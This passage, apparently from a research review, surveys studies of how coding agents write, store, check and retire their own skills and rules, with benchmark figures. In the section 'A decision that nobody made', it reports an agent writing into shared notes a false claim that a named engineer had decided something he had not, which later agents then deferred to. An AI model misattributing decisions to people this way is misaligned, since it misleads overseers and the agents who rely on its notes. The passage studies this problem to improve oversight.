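| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | +24.8 | −11.5 |

The benefit of curated skills is probably somewhat inflated, because the team rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The losses from self-written skills had three causes: agents never found some of the skills, writing them took effort away from the task, and some contained mistakes stated with confidence. Only the third cause involves wrong rules, so the drop overstates how bad the rules were.

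These agents also wrote their skills before trying the task, so they had no results to learn from. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a system that starts from a generic skill and repeatedly optimises it. On the same benchmark, its skills had a pass rate of 60.7%, against 56.4% for curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for ordinary self-written ones. So agents can write better rules than people do, at least where a script can reliably mark the results, though the author of an ordinary project note seldom has one.

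### Lessons that carry errors forward

*More Memory, Worse Agents* tested how much harm a wrong lesson does. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills on the same subject, one correct and one wrong. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 tasks in a simulated world of apps. It solved 40% with the correct skills, 23% with no skills and 20% with the wrong ones. The difference between wrong skills and none is a single task, so the result shows the benefit of good skills more clearly than the harm of bad ones.

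A second experiment tested whether agents should store lessons at all. Before a task, the agent looked up records of similar past tasks and could turn them into guidance. One version discarded the guidance after the task, while the other stored it for later tasks. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons. On household tasks in a text-based game, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

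The records also contain mistakes, but they describe what happened, and the agent works out what that means for the next task. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents that stored only records succeeded 53.5% of the time. Agents that stored both records and lessons succeeded 49.3% of the time, so the lessons seem to have made the records less useful. Agents that wrote temporary guidance succeeded 59.9% of the time.

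The researchers also checked whether errors in one lesson spread to later ones. They flagged a lesson as suspect if agents that retrieved it succeeded less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from runs that had used a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect themselves. This is consistent with errors spreading but doesn't prove it, because some lessons may come up more often in difficult tasks.

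In a 2025 experiment, *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* isolated the effect of errors in the records by comparing memories of the driving agent's own routes with memories of the correct routes. The agent immediately did worse with its own routes. Human inspection would not have removed the gap entirely, since the agent's routes always differ a little from the best ones.

### A decision that nobody made

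An error is harder to correct when the notes attribute it to a person. *The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) is a software engineer's account of a team of agents that share a folder of documents. While reading one agent's reasoning, Ward saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had put the claim in the notes, and the current agent could not tell where it came from.

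Ward reports that this has happened a few times. One person's account can't establish how common the problem is, but the mechanism is plausible. Developers train agents to defer to people, so an agent that might question a colleague's note will accept one that attributes the decision to a human. Ward noticed only by happening to read the reasoning as it appeared.

The notes therefore need to record who wrote each rule, much as evidence codes in protein databases record what supports a label. If a rule is attributed to a user, it should also link to the user's message so that a later agent can check it.

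### Turning corrections into checks

*TellOnce* describes a system that builds this link into every rule. When a user corrects an agent, the system turns the correction into a rule in several steps:

1. An LLM decides whether the message contains a lasting correction. "Be detailed this time" does not, but "from now on, be more detailed" does.
2. It works out the requested behaviour, where it applies and any exceptions, and supports this with exact quotations from the user.
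3. It compares the result with the existing rules, and revises one of them if possible instead of adding a near-duplicate.
4. It tries to write a check that specifies what evidence to examine and what counts as a violation. A program can enforce a word limit, for example, while most other rules need an LLM judge.
5. It writes three to nine test cases, and a separate LLM call labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check enters service only if the labels agree and the check gets every case right.

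Suppose a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." After an edit, a check for this rule compares the old comment with the new one. Rewording the explanation is fine, but deleting it while keeping the workaround is a violation. If the system never captured the old comment, the check returns "unknown", which does not count as a pass.

Many rules can't be checked this way. In a test with 31 rules, 19 concerned behaviour that the system could not reliably judge from what it observed. "Consider unusual inputs before you start writing" would be an example, because the finished file doesn't show what the agent considered first. The system correctly wrote no checks for any of these 19. It wrote checks for 11 of the other 12 rules, and eight of those checks passed every test case. About three quarters of the rules therefore had no fully validated check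 and could serve only as advice.

Agents follow a user's preferences more often when their rules come with checks. In a test based on one user's past corrections, six models followed an average of 31.6% of the user's preferences without rules, 54.0% with the relevant rules as text, and 70.1% when the rules came with checks. In a larger test with simulated users, checks and the revisions they triggered cut the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers that broke a preference from 49.8% to 34.7%. Task scores hardly changed.

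The larger test may overstate how well the system works, because one model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, wrote and ran the checks, and scored the violations. If it misread a preference, it could have made the same mistake in every role. The checks also test only whether an agent obeys a rule, so they enforce a mistaken rule if the user was wrong or the system misunderstood the user.

### Why a library gets worse as it grows

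Adding rules to a library can make it worse even if every rule is correct. As *TellOnce*'s library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the system missed more of the relevant rules and selected more irrelevant ones.

If a task needs ten rules, then at the measured rates the small library supplies about 9.3 of them, along with 1.7 irrelevant ones. The large library supplies only eight, along with twice as many irrelevant ones (3.4).

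Yet the system became much stricter as the library grew. In this example, it picks 4.5% of the irrelevant rules in the small library but only 0.7% of those in the large one. The large library has 13 times as many irrelevant rules, so the system still picks more of them in total, just as a low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms when attacks are rare. The test covered only 16 tasks, so these rates are rough.

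The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) also reports that simple retrieval often starts to get worse once a library holds somewhere between tens and hundreds of skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that agents did substantially worse when they had to choose the right skills from a set of only five that included distractors.

Repeated edits degrade rules in a different way. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6. Each repair had fixed a real failure, but few later spreadsheets would need it. In another skill, the instruction for copying numbers was first to keep the units, then to drop units that the question already stated, and it was then changed again for currencies. Pythia's prompts went through similar overcorrections.

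A good rule can also become obsolete. *SkillForge* (2026) collects cases in which once-useful skills began to interfere with the agent's work, mostly because their procedures were too rigid.

### Testing and removing rules

Researchers have measured the effects of keeping performance records, removing unused rules and testing rules before storing them, though mostly outside everyday coding projects. Fixed expiry dates for rules and human review of their combined effects are still only proposals.

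In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had an LLM write text patterns that find personal information in court decisions. For each rule, the system records how often it matched on held-out text and how often it was right, and it discounts small counts. For a rule that was right on both of its two matches, the 95% lower bound on accuracy is only 34%, compared with 89% for a rule that was right 95 times out of 100. One rule for quantities had a perfect record from two matches, but it also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, and its F1 score on the test was 5.7 out of 100.

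The researchers added the parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Version | Dates, codes and quantities | Names, places and other types | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Repeated revision | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Revision with a held-out test | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| The same, with an agent that also merges and removes rules | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
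| The same, with more rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Accepting a change only if it passed the held-out test clearly helped with both groups. The evidence for merging and removing rules is mixed. Scores fell at first, but after more rounds nine rules did about as well as 36 had. The agent that merged rules also criticised and steered the writing of new ones, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of merging. Results also vary from run to run.

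Finally, the system drops any rule whose removal doesn't lower the overall score. Tools that prune compiler rules instead drop any rule that follows from the others. Project notes usually lack both the labelled examples that the first method needs and the formal language that the second needs.

An LLM can screen lessons without labelled examples, but the results are again mixed. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, screening by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate on simulated shopping tasks from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that stored its lessons. Giving the screened lessons to the agent that normally discards its guidance lowered that agent's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

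*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* comes closest to testing an expiry date for such rules. Agents attempted the same machine-learning task 50 or 100 times and wrote lessons as they went. Deleting any lesson that went unused for five attempts in a row improved results by 4.1% on average, compared with keeping everything. Turning proven lessons into standing rules improved results by 3.0%, and merging similar lessons improved them by 2.2%. Deletion helped with all three models on both benchmarks.

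But this method removes rules because they are unused, even if they are correct, and keeps wrong rules that are in use. The rule about skipping login tests would never expire, because agents would use it every day. The correct instructions for a yearly release would expire before anyone needed them. A fixed expiry date would bring both up for review, as it would for exclusions in security rules, but it would create work for the reviewer.

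Other systems retire rules that perform badly. When an agent has used several rules, the system must work out which one caused a failure. *SkillForge* gave all the skills in a run the same credit or blame. When it instead left out one skill at a time, 93% of the retirement decisions stayed the same. *Selm* (2026) describes a "graveyard" that stops a retired skill from returning under the same name, although an agent could still write the same mistake in different words.

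Retiring harmful skills also depends on detecting their failures. *Beyond Gain* (2026) cites a finding that a judge biased towards passing bad work silently disables retirement, because harmful skills keep their good records.

### Reviewing the rules together

Notes can conflict with each other, as compiler rules can. "Run all the tests before every change" and "stop any command that takes longer than a minute" are both reasonable, but an agent can't follow both if the tests take ten minutes.

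*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a human checkpoint for such conflicts. The system it describes learns what investors want by asking them questions. It starts with rules from survey data, for example that older investors tend to plan over a shorter period. A developer sees each rule as an English sentence and can accept, edit or drop it. Because the system also stores the rules in a formal language, the checkpoint can show what the approved rules imply together, including conflicts that nobody would notice by reading them separately.

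Tiwari and colleagues tested the system's investment recommendations on simulated investors, but they did not test whether the checkpoint helps people find bad rules. The checkpoint would be harder to build for coding agents because their notes are in ordinary language, and a program can't reliably derive what those notes imply together.

A project could measure the joint effect of its agent's notes by running the agent on past tasks with and without the whole set. This would reveal serious damage. But Gloaguen and colleagues could not distinguish a 2% loss from chance with four agents and 138 tasks, so a single project would be unlikely to detect a loss that small.
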